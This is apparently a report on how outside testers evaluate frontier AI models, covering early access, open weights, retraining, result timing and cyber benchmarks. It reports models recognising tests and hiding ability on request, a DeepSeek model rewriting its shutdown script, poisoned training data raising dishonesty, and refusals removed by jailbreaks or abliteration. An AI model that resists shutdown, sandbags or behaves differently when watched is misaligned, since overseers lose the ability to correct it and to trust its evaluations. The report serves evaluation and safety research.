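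Repeated attempts raised scores on all five tests in the UK study, by between 6 and 17 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a model gained 25 points from further attempts if the testers told it whether each answer was right, but only 9 if they didn't. That feedback is more realistic for some tasks than for others. A hacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked, but a novice carrying out a laboratory procedure may not know which of a model's five suggestions is correct.

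There is less evidence on tools. Version 1.0 used four sets of biology questions designed for models with outside tools, such as literature search, but gave the models none. On one set about published papers, experts scored 70% and the best model scored 42.7%. These scores don't show how much of the gap a search tool would have closed, and the laboratory itself urged caution.

The wording of the instructions can have a large effect, though the clearest figures concern safe behaviour, not ability. For version 1.5, Liu and colleagues had agents look for useful software online, where they came across malicious code. Gemini 3 Pro used the code in 95% of tests. When the testers added a reminder that downloaded code might be unsafe, the figure fell to 3%. The same reminder had no effect on Seed-OSS, which stayed at 89%. In the laboratory's hacking tests, more detailed guidance generally helped,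 but some models failed with a detailed guide and succeeded with a simple one.

Further training can also change results substantially, as the laboratory found with open models. In its dishonesty experiment, training data containing just 1% bad medical advice raised Qwen3-235B's rate of dishonesty by about 30 percentage points. In another experiment, training a small Qwen model to resist persuasion reduced the average change in its opinions by 62%. A score therefore applies only to the version tested, and someone able to retrain the model may end up with a very different one. Neither experiment shows how much hidden hacking or biology ability retraining would bring out.

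### Why the public version is still worth testing

Most people who use a proprietary model will only use the public version, with its filters on, so that version is the right one to test for what harm the public could do with the product today. Testing an unprotected version would exaggerate that danger, though testing the public version can understate the model's capabilities.

A provider's guardrails can make a large difference to test results. The DeepSeek model that Concordia AI assessed tried to rewrite its shutdown script more than three times as often without the provider's guardrails as with them. Which rate is more relevant depends on whether someone uses the model through DeepSeek's own service, where the guardrails apply, or runs it without them.

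Testing after release also avoids the problem that an early checkpoint may differ from the final model. An API customer tests the released product, including any filter that the provider added or broke just before release.

A fair test of the public version has to include attempts to get around its safeguards, such as the Beijing institute's jailbreaks. But if those attempts fail, the tester learns only that those particular jailbreaks don't work. If someone finds a better method a month later, users could reach abilities that the safeguards had blocked, and a tester who never measured those abilities can't say how dangerous that is. The same applies if thieves take the weights, or if the provider removes the filters for selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

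A test score can also overstate how much a model would help an attacker, even when the score is a sound lower bound on how many questions the model can answer. Liu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which GPT-4 answered 60–75% of a set of hazardous-knowledge questions correctly, while people who used various models did no better than people who had only the internet.

Developers and governments therefore need both measurements. They can judge whether the current safeguards are adequate by testing the public version, but they have to know what the model can do without safeguards to decide how strong those safeguards need to be or whether to publish the weights.

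### Models that recognise a test

Even full access does not guarantee an accurate result, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. In June 2026 Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, reported that several leading Chinese models do this, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 showed signs of recognising the test in 60% of cases. DeepSeek's V4 Pro did so in 17%, and in its written reasoning it identified a scenario as fictional, according to *Evaluating AI That Outgrows Our Tests*, the notice for a talk on the findings.

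These figures measure how often the models recognised a test, and the models may have changed their behaviour less often than that. The lower figure for DeepSeek's model does not prove that it is easier to test, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

A model that recognizes that it is being tested might behave better than usual, so that testers overestimate its safety, or do badly on purpose, so that they underestimate its ability. The Shanghai laboratory looked for both in version 1.0. It told models either that they were being evaluated or that they were in normal use, then compared how often jailbreaks worked. Most models behaved similarly in the two conditions, but some advanced reasoning models were moderately deceptive. In another experiment, it told models to aim for a particular low score on a general-knowledge test. The models that were best at reasoning and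 following instructions were also better at this, which shows that they can hide their ability on request but is weaker evidence that they would do so unprompted.

The problem also affects Western models and testers with early access. Apollo Research, a British testing group, examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release and found low rates of deception, but was concerned that the model might simply have recognised the tests.

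Deeper access can at least help testers notice when a model suspects a test or deliberately underperforms. Its full reasoning sometimes shows that suspicion, as it did with DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Its internal signals may reveal deliberate underperformance even when the reasoning doesn't, and researchers have had some success using them to detect it in open models. Customers of a public API don't get those signals, and often don't get the full reasoning either.

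## What does a tester gain from downloadable weights?

A tester who has a model's weights can run, study and alter a copy without asking the developer. But the tester has to supply the computers, and the largest open models need more than many research groups have.

The best-documented examples come from the US and UK institutes' tests of Chinese models, to which they have no known early access.

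### What testers can do with their own copy

A downloaded model stays the same, as UK AISI points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its July 2026 comparison of open and closed models. Testers can therefore ask an old model new questions. In late 2025, CAISI measured how often Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. CAISI had enlarged its question set since its previous report, so the old scores were no longer comparable, but it could produce new scores for two versions of DeepSeek R1. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, similar to the newer R1, and with 7% in English.

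Testers with their own copy of a model can also keep their questions private. A provider receives every question a tester sends through its API and could use them to train its next model. In PortBench, a CAISI test whose tasks are unpublished, models rewrite command-line programs in another programming language. CAISI runs Chinese open-weight models on servers it controls, so their developers don't see the tasks. It reaches American models through cloud services, so it has to send the tasks outside its own servers.

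Having the weights also makes refusals easier to interpret. The tester's own server has no provider's filter, so a refusal comes from the model.

Downloadable weights also let a tester study the model's internals. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A tester running the model can record the activations during honest and dishonest answers and train a simple program to tell the two apart. The tester can also change the activations partway through and see how the answer changes. UK AISI says its Model Transparency team does some research that requires weights. CAISI's reports on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro contain only results from questions and tasks, so they don't show what studying the internals would have added.

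Finally, testers can train the model further, to bring out abilities or to see whether a safeguard still works afterwards. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported on whether leaving dangerous material out of the training data protects open-weight models that work with proteins. It found that the method was effective but would not necessarily withstand further training. A tester who could only send requests to such a model would have seen that the method worked, but could not have tested whether further training would undo it.

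### Training models on flawed data

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's experiment on dishonesty used downloadable weights. Liu and colleagues retrained four of the seven open-weight models in version 1.5 of their report: ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. They did not retrain Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, the largest of the seven.

The researchers added bad medical advice to a fixed amount of ordinary training data, which consisted of instructions and good responses. The bad share was 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%, and a control group had none. To test each model for dishonesty, they asked a neutral question to find out what it believed, then asked again in a situation that put pressure on it to say something else. They counted the second answer as dishonest if it contradicted the first.

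The team found a rise of about 30 percentage points for Qwen3-235B with 1% bad advice, and about 24 points for Seed-OSS. Larger shares of bad advice had larger effects.

The 1% figures need some caution because Liu and colleagues measured the change against the original model, and their written results give no figure for the control group. Retraining on harmless data can also weaken a model's safe behaviour, so some of the 30 points may have nothing to do with the bad advice. The larger effects at higher shares of bad data are better evidence that the bad data mattered.

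The laboratory also compared obvious errors with subtle ones in medicine, mathematics and programming. The subtle errors often did as much damage as the obvious ones, and sometimes more in Seed-OSS. In another version of the experiment, the laboratory trained models on conversations that simulated biased users had rated highly, and this also made the models less honest. Feedback from real people might have a weaker or less consistent effect.

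A company could repeat this by accident if it downloads an open model and trains it on its own records, which will probably contain some errors. A test of the original model would not show how the retrained one behaves.

### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July. CAISI staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on their own cloud servers, without using an API from Z.ai or any other company. They warned that tests through those APIs might give different results, especially for safeguards.

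Running a model yourself creates a new source of error, because a wrong setting can make a good model look weak. CAISI used the settings that Z.ai recommends. It also ran a compressed version, which stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own users. To check its setup, CAISI repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, one on graduate-level science and one on competition mathematics, and reproduced the results.

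This check had already helped CAISI interpret a disagreement with DeepSeek. By DeepSeek's own tests, its V4 Pro model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. In its April 2026 evaluation, CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, so the disagreement more likely came from the choice of tests than from a badly configured copy. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, and some had unpublished questions. On one of those, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 63%.

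CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics using Z.ai's prompt, which tells the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and its confidence. GLM-5.2 scored 95.5% to 98.6% on three sets of competition problems, about level with Claude Opus 4.8. Its scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt, so a tester who had not read Z.ai's instructions would probably have ranked GLM-5.2 clearly lower.

The results were less close in hacking and programming:

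| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: turning known flaws into attacks | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive: difficult hacking challenges | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |

CAISI ran the American models in this table with their system-level safeguards off, which makes the comparison fair because a downloaded GLM-5.2 has no such safeguards. If CAISI had used the public versions of the American models, filters might have blocked some of the hacking tasks and made the American lead look smaller than it was.

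CAISI tested the safeguards of the American models as the public gets them, with filters on, and those of GLM-5.2 as downloaded, with nothing added. That is the right comparison for judging the risk from criminals who run the model themselves, but it is of little use for judging the risk from people who use Z.ai's own service, which may have filters that CAISI did not test.

### What CAISI's scores leave out

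CAISI did not test any version of a model with its trained refusals removed. People who have the weights can remove refusals by "abliteration", which means finding the pattern of activations that accompanies a refusal and editing it out. CAISI says its safeguard results therefore show only how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2 through prompts and are not worst-case estimates.

Removing the refusals would probably have changed little in the hacking tests. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 published jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI gave it tools and asked it to build an attack, so the share of blocked tasks in the lower-bound formula was close to zero for this kind of work. In UK AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused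 a task, mostly when it involved taking apart a compiled program, and the testers got past this by asking again.

In biology, however, GLM-5.2 refused some sensitive questions, though fewer than the American models did. An altered version might answer all of them. CAISI measured only whether the model answered and in how much detail, so it is unclear how many answers were correct.

Further training could have made a much larger difference to the hacking scores. Z.ai reports that it more than doubled the ExploitBench score within two months by training the same base model further to make GLM-5.3. On those figures, CAISI's 21.4% was far below the most that the underlying model could do.

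Few outsiders could match Z.ai's training, but a government or a rich criminal group might manage part of it. UK AISI did no special elicitation for open models either, and thought its setup "likely slightly underestimates" them. That seems reasonable for someone who only improves the prompts and tools, but the underestimate is probably more than slight for someone who can retrain the model.

The institutes had the weights, so they didn't need a developer's permission to try this. It would have taken time, computers and suitable training data. It would also have left them with a more dangerous model to keep secure.

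### Testing Kimi K3 without the weights

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the two institutes published their joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They ran only a selection of hacking tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they did not explain.

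Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. There is no evidence that this shortage caused the institutes' difficulty, but such shortages are a risk for anyone testing through a provider's servers in the first days after a launch.

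One of the selected tests was ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from websites. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. The model can collect up to 16 flags per flaw. The first are for reaching the faulty code and crashing the program. Later flags require reading and changing the program's memory, and the hardest stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target.

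Kimi K3 collected 32% of the flags and GLM-5.2 collected 24%. Partial progress counts towards the score, so 32% does not mean that Kimi K3 could build a complete attack for a third of the flaws. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, and neither did GLM-5.2, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also reports. The strongest models achieved it on 20 flaws on average.

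*ExploitBench* (2026) describes a similar divide among earlier models. Agents running Kimi, MiniMax and GLM models tended to get stuck at an early stage, while those running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 got one stage further. Mythos Preview usually got past both points, and then completed the final stage in roughly 18 of 21 cases.

UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step practice network on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 took over the whole network in one of ten attempts, while two of the strongest models did so in six and seven. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying.

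Having fewer tests also made the overall estimate less precise. CAISI combines scores with a method from educational testing, called item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. On CAISI's scale, the chance p that a model solves a task is:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((δ − θ) / 400))

A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task, so if the weaker model solves a task half the time, the stronger one should solve it about 91% of the time. In CAISI's April evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 for overall ability and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999. By the same formula, Opus 4.6 should solve a task about 76% of the time if DeepSeek V4 Pro solves it half the time.

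The method can place a model that has been given only some of the tests, but with more uncertainty. Kimi K3's position for hacking came from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' positions came from a wider range of tasks. If a model is unusually good or bad at attacking web browsers, a position based only on ExploitBench would be misleading.

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 covered nine capability tests, the model's safeguards, and attacks that try to hijack an AI agent through its emails or documents. The Kimi K3 report covered two capability tests and included a brief finding on safeguards. It was narrower partly because the institutes didn't have Kimi K3's weights, and partly because they had only one week with the model, while CAISI had about three weeks with GLM-5.2.

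UK AISI planned to test Kimi K3 again once the weights were out. The institutes updated their joint page on 12 August, but it still describes a preliminary test. UK AISI's blog listed no separate post on a second test by late October, and in December NIST's list of updates included an assessment of GLM-5.3 but no fuller one of Kimi K3. The institutes may have tested the model again without publishing the results.

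### Why GLM-5.2 has two scores

GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July report and 24% in the joint test two weeks later. The institutes do not explain the difference, although both tests used the same public model.

The gap between the two scores could be due to chance. CAISI reports a standard error of 0.9 percentage points for the first score. If the second was about as uncertain, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 20. Different settings are at least as plausible an explanation. For the first test, CAISI had rebuilt ExploitBench in Inspect, switched on a feature called AutoNudge and allowed 300 messages per task. The joint page doesn't give the corresponding settings. Z.ai's own figure for GLM-5.2, 24.4%, is close to the second score, but that doesn't show which setup is better.

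Downloaded weights give testers a model that won't change, but nobody else can repeat their result until they also publish their prompts, tools and limits. A gap of 2.6 points hardly matters when the strongest models are so far ahead, though it would matter a good deal if a developer or government had set a threshold at 23%.

Outsiders also can't repeat tests whose tasks are secret, which limits how far they can check CAISI's work. CAISI is not a neutral party, since its staff are supposed to help ensure American dominance of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In 2025, CAISI announced that DeepSeek's models had trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption in its first evaluation of the company. A sceptical reader in Beijing could download the same models and rerun the public tests,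 but couldn't rerun PortBench.

Some evidence suggests that CAISI also reports results that favour Chinese companies. In 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, and UK AISI reached the same conclusion from 70 tasks of its own. UK AISI rated GLM-5.2 a little lower on the practice network, level with Opus 4.5. The two institutes work closely together, but they used largely different tests.

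Once a model's weights are public, more distant testers can evaluate it too. After Z.ai published GLM-5.3, Japan's AI Safety Institute released its own evaluation on 30 October, which 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on the research group Epoch AI's hacking index.

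A competitor can also test an open model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Because Anthropic sells Claude, readers have reason to want an independent check, and anyone with enough computing power can try to provide one.

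### The cost of running a large model

To run a model at a useful speed, a tester has to fit its weights into the memory of AI chips. At 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes, so a model with a billion parameters needs two gigabytes (GB). Compressing the weights to 8 bits halves that, and 4 bits halves it again. The table shows the minimum memory for five models and how many of Nvidia's 141 GB H200 chips would hold the 8-bit version.

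| Model | Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | H200 chips at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 14 GB | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 470 GB | 235 GB | 118 GB | 2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 1,506 GB | 753 GB | 377 GB | 6 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB | 8 |
| MiniMax M4 | 2.74 trillion | 5,480 GB | 2,740 GB | 1,370 GB | 20 |

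In practice a tester needs more memory than this, because the model also uses memory to keep track of the text it is working on. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters. Servers commonly hold eight chips, so at 8 bits per parameter the model fits on one server of H200s. M4 would need three servers, if MiniMax publishes the weights as planned. Many university groups have far less hardware than that to spare.

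Most of these models use only a small part of their parameters at a time. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, for example, describes 896 groups of parameters, called experts, of which the model selects 16 for each piece of text. This saves computation but little memory, because the next piece of text may need different experts. Moonshot AI also trained Kimi K3 to work with 4-bit weights, which take up less memory, so testers don't have to compress the model themselves, which might damage it.

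Retraining takes far more memory. A common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer must store the planned changes and a record of earlier ones as well as the weights. Gemma-3-27B would need 432 GB, or four H200s, and a trillion-parameter model would need about 16,000 GB, or 114 H200s. Other methods use less memory by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones, but they may not reveal as much of what the model can do.

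A group without such hardware can pay another company to host an open model. UK AISI estimated that, at the developers' list prices, one full-length attempt at its practice network would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. Ten attempts with GLM-5.2 would cost about $460, far less than a server. But the group would be sending requests to someone else's computers, much like an API customer, except that it could choose between hosts. The host could compress the model or add filters, and the group could not look inside the model.

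The evidence on Chinese evaluators' computing power is indirect. The eight GPUs that the Shanghai AI Laboratory used for its 2025 report were probably too few to retrain the largest open models, but by early 2026 it was retraining Qwen3-235B. That would take about 27 H200s with the common method, so the lab had either obtained more GPUs or used a method that needs fewer. Liu and colleagues retrained four of the models on their list but not the two largest, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.7, possibly because they lacked computing power. However, they also left out MiniMax-M2.1, which is slightly smaller than Qwen3-235B, so size can't be the whole explanation.

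The laboratory trains its own Intern models, so it must have more computing power than its safety reports used, but it is unclear how much of it the safety team gets. Smaller groups probably have less. The Fudan researchers who studied self-replication in 2024 used models of 70 and 72 billion parameters, and Concordia AI used an API even when DeepSeek was paying for the assessment. This suggests that some Chinese groups gain less than one might expect from the right to download a trillion-parameter model, though it doesn't prove that they couldn't run one.

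### Access route and nationality

Google has an agreement with CAISI but no known agreement with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The laboratory could still retrain Google's Gemma on bad medical advice because Google had published the weights. It could not do that to GPT-5.2 without OpenAI's cooperation. CAISI likewise had no known arrangement with the Chinese companies that developed GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. It could still run many tests on GLM-5.2, but the joint team could run only a few on Kimi K3.

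In these cases, how a tester gets access to a model matters more than the tester's or developer's nationality. Nationality still matters when someone has to grant access, as with the American bans on sales in mainland China and MiniMax's restricted edition of M4. It also influences what testers look for. CAISI measures agreement with Communist Party talking points, while some Chinese evaluators look for content their own government dislikes.

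Testers can examine a model with published weights largely without anyone's permission, but only in the version the developer chose to publish. If other Chinese companies keep their best models on their own servers, as Alibaba does with Qwen3-max, the American and British institutes will more often be limited to the kind of test they ran on Kimi K3.

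## How late do the results arrive?

Testers who wait for the public API or the weights start work when other people already have the model. How much the delay matters depends on who needs the result, so it helps to time a test in two ways.

### Two clocks

Two times matter here: how long a result takes to reach someone who can still delay or change the release, usually the developer and sometimes a government, and how long it takes to become public. Early access shortens the first but may not shorten the second.

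Anthropic and the public both got outside test results quickly for Claude Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI received an early version of the model on 22 September 2025, according to that year's survey of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Outside testers sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings so that the company could try to reproduce them, so it had some results days before it launched the model on 29 September. Anthropic published its own short summary of the outside findings with the launch.

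Under OpenAI's terms, the public can wait much longer for results. In its answers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the summer edition of the same survey, OpenAI said that outside testers need its approval to publish the results of pre-release tests. It also has the final say on what its system cards include. Some findings by CAISI and UK AISI stay internal, so the public may never see them. OpenAI says the testers prefer this.

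The same testers can publish without OpenAI's approval if they test the released model. Testers who want to publish freely therefore have a reason to repeat their work after launch, when the results are less useful to the developer.

American state laws speed up public disclosure a little. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to summarise, by the time they deploy a new frontier model, how far outside evaluators were involved. The public learns from this that someone tested the model, but a developer could comply without giving the findings.

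Test results can also arrive before launch but after the developer's own staff have started using the model widely. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished their work on GPT-5.5 after the model was in broad use inside the company. The same was true of GPT-5 in 2025. Meta said its outside tests came before broad internal use. The order matters most for the danger that a model misbehaves on the developer's own computers, which can happen before any customer has access.

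Government officials may know the results of a test before everyone else, even when the model is public. CAISI (2026) finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026 and published the assessment on 17 July. The report has the earlier date on its cover but includes Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so CAISI must have updated it after finishing the assessment. For nine days, US officials had findings that a company considering GLM-5.2 could not read. Both dates were too late to affect the release, because the weights had been public since 16 June.

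### How long the public waited

The publication lag is the number of days between a model's release and the publication of an outside test of it. It ranges from zero days to more than five months.

| Outside tester | Model | Release | Result public | Lag (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, CAISI and others, in OpenAI's system card | GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | At launch | 0 |
| UK AISI and others, in Anthropic's system card | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | At launch | 0 |
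| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 (API) | 23 July 2026 | 7 |
| Fangcun AI | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17 October 2026 | October 2026 | 14 at most |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 (weights) | 17 July 2026 | 31 |
| Liu and colleagues | Doubao-seed-1-8 | 28 December 2025 | 15 February 2026 | 49 |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | GLM-5.3 | 28 August 2026 (weights) | 30 October 2026 | 63 |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 15 February 2026 | 66 |
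| Concordia AI | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 13 August 2026 | 26 November 2026 | 105 |
| Liu and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 15 February 2026 | 139 |
| Liu and colleagues | Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 | 5 September 2025 | 15 February 2026 | 163 |

Some of these figures could be off by a few days. The release dates for Doubao, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2 come from the version numbers in their names. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's date is the one on its report, which may have been published later, as CAISI's report was published more than a week after the date on it.

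The lag also depends on which release date is used. CAISI's lag for GLM-5.2 is 34 days when counted from 13 June, the day Z.ai's subscribers got the model. The Kimi K3 test appeared four days before Moonshot AI planned to publish the weights, which left a little time for someone to act on the results.

The amount of testing explains more of the variation in the table than the tester's country does. Fangcun AI published within two weeks because it tested one model. The joint team published its Kimi K3 results in a week, but had run only two capability tests. The Shanghai laboratory tested 13 models together, so its results for the older models came out only after it had tested the newer ones. One report can therefore have a lag of 49 days for one model and 163 days for another.

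Most of the Shanghai lag came before the laboratory had finished testing. Its evaluation period ended on 31 January, 15 days before the date on the report:

GPT-5.2: 51 days to the end of testing + 15 days to the report = 66 days

Claude Sonnet 4.5: 124 days to the end of testing + 15 days to the report = 139 days

Writing faster could have saved at most 15 days. Publishing each model's results as soon as they were ready would have saved far more, but it would have made the comparison less tidy.

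Concordia AI's regular monitoring also has a built-in delay. Its report on the first quarter of 2026 came out 59 days after the quarter ended. Readers outside China may wait longer. Concordia AI's English newsletter covered the results from the platform's second version 24 days after that version launched in Shanghai.

General tests of ability can be much quicker. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) came out on 17 June, a day after the weights. The company, which compares models and the services that host them, gave GLM-5.2 a score of 51 on its index, seven points ahead of the next open-weight models. A month later, CAISI published its own conclusion that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

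CAISI used the extra month for work that the index does not cover, including tests of hacking and safeguards. A company choosing a model could learn almost at once how capable GLM-5.2 was, but had to wait another 30 days for CAISI's findings on how easily someone could misuse the model.

### When the next model arrives first

A two-month lag matters because a developer can announce a model's successor in that time. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 59 days after it published the weights of GLM-5.2. Bloomberg described the company as "iterating fast", according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026).

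One way to judge a lag is to ask how much of a model's time as its developer's newest is left when the result appears:

Share left = 1 − lag / days until the next model

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 appeared 31 days into the 59 days between GLM-5.2 and the announcement of GLM-5.3, with about 47% of that period remaining. The Shanghai laboratory's GPT-5.2 results had a lag of 66 days. With the same lag, a report on GLM-5.2 would have appeared a week after the announcement of GLM-5.3.

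Newer models from the same companies were already out when some of the other results appeared:

| Model tested | Newer model from the same company | Timing of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4, by the Shanghai laboratory | Grok 4.1, 17 November 2025 | 90 days after the newer model |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, by Concordia AI | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 17 October 2026 | 40 days after |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, by the Shanghai laboratory | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | The same month |
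| GLM-5.2, by CAISI | GLM-5.3, 14 August 2026 | 28 days before |

Two of these are loose matches. Claude Opus 4.6 belongs to a different line from Sonnet, and V4.1 Flash does not directly replace V4 Pro. Grok is the clearest case. The Shanghai laboratory tested Grok-4, although the model card for Grok 4.1 came out 75 days before testing stopped. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI reported that Grok 4.1 had become more manipulative and more deceptive. Manipulation and deception are two of the five areas in the Shanghai report, so its results for Grok-4 may have made xAI's current model look safer than it was.

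A competitor can also overtake a model before its test results appear. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 the day before CAISI published its report on GLM-5.2. Within a week, the joint test had found Kimi K3 better at hacking than GLM-5.2. This did not contradict CAISI's conclusion, which was only that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model "when it was released".

These lags are short by academic standards. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models between 2023 and 2026. Among the 2026 publications that tested a model with an identified and dated successor, 97% came out after that successor. The share of all 2026 publications would be lower, because the figure excludes models with no identified successor. Many of the papers are about medicine, and dangerous-capability testers tend to work faster than medical journals.

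Gabashvili found that, among journal articles published after the tested model's successor and with a usable record of when the journal received them, 80.6% were submitted when the successor was already out, so slow peer review is not the main reason for the delay. Models in preprints, which researchers post without waiting for a journal, were on average 109 days younger than models in newly submitted journal manuscripts. More complex evaluations did not involve significantly older models than simple ones.

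Some researchers also start with a model that is already behind. *Frontier Lag* used Epoch AI's index of overall ability to compare the models in thousands of papers with the best one available at the time of testing. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

That gap is probably an overestimate. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full text include test dates, so the audit had to estimate most dates. Among 746 papers that included a date, the median gap was 3.52 points. This smaller figure doesn't rely on estimated dates, although researchers who are careful about dates may also be more careful to test recent models.

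Old results keep some of their value after a new release. Many customers stay with an older model, and people who have downloaded one can run it indefinitely. Results that come out after a closed model's release can also still be early for open models of similar ability. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, an open model, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The Shanghai laboratory published its results for GPT-5.2 two months after OpenAI's customers got the model, but four months before anyone could download one of similar ability.

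This kind of forecast is rough because a model can match GPT-5.2 on average and still be ahead of it in a dangerous area. GLM-5.2, for example, was closer to the newer Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking. Models also differ in their safeguards.

### How much time early testers get

Testers with early access deliver results sooner partly because they have to stop testing earlier. Charnock and colleagues found in January 2026 that the time allowed before release ranged from none to more than 20 working days. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations.

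The Future of Life Institute asked developers for the longest continuous access that any outside tester had before a release. The answers cover only some companies:

| Developer | 2025 survey | Summer 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | More than 2 and up to 3 weeks (GPT-5) | More than 2 and up to 3 weeks (GPT-5.5) |
| Google DeepMind | More than 3 and up to 5 weeks (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | More than 2 and up to 3 weeks (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
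| xAI | More than 5 weeks (Grok-4) | Did not answer the survey |
| Anthropic | No length given (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | No length given (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Z.ai | No length given (GLM-4.6) | No outside tests commissioned (GLM-5) |

Three weeks is 15 working days, so the 2026 figures for OpenAI and Google DeepMind are at least five working days short of the European standard. They are also the longest periods, and other testers of the same models may have had less time. By UK AISI's estimates, three weeks is enough to run a light round of automated tests and start the more thorough work.

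UK AISI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 for five working days, from one Monday to the next, which is a quarter of the European standard. Anthropic needed some of that time to check the findings and write its summary.

Google DeepMind's answer suggests that its testers are getting less time, but Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro may not be comparable. The company described 3 Pro as its most recent new flagship and so treated 3.1 Pro as an update, which might reasonably need a shorter test.

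In 2025, Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that CAICT had evaluated its model for "general safety issues". It also said it gave outside testers a version without safety training and set no limit on the number of requests. If that is accurate, a Chinese state body had better technical access before a release than many Western testers get. But the answer doesn't describe the tests in any detail, and Z.ai commissioned no outside tests before releasing GLM-5.

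Charnock and colleagues complain that outside testers still tend to get "days rather than weeks" to test a model. They argue that a short test can overstate a danger as well as miss one, because testers have no time to repeat a surprising result.

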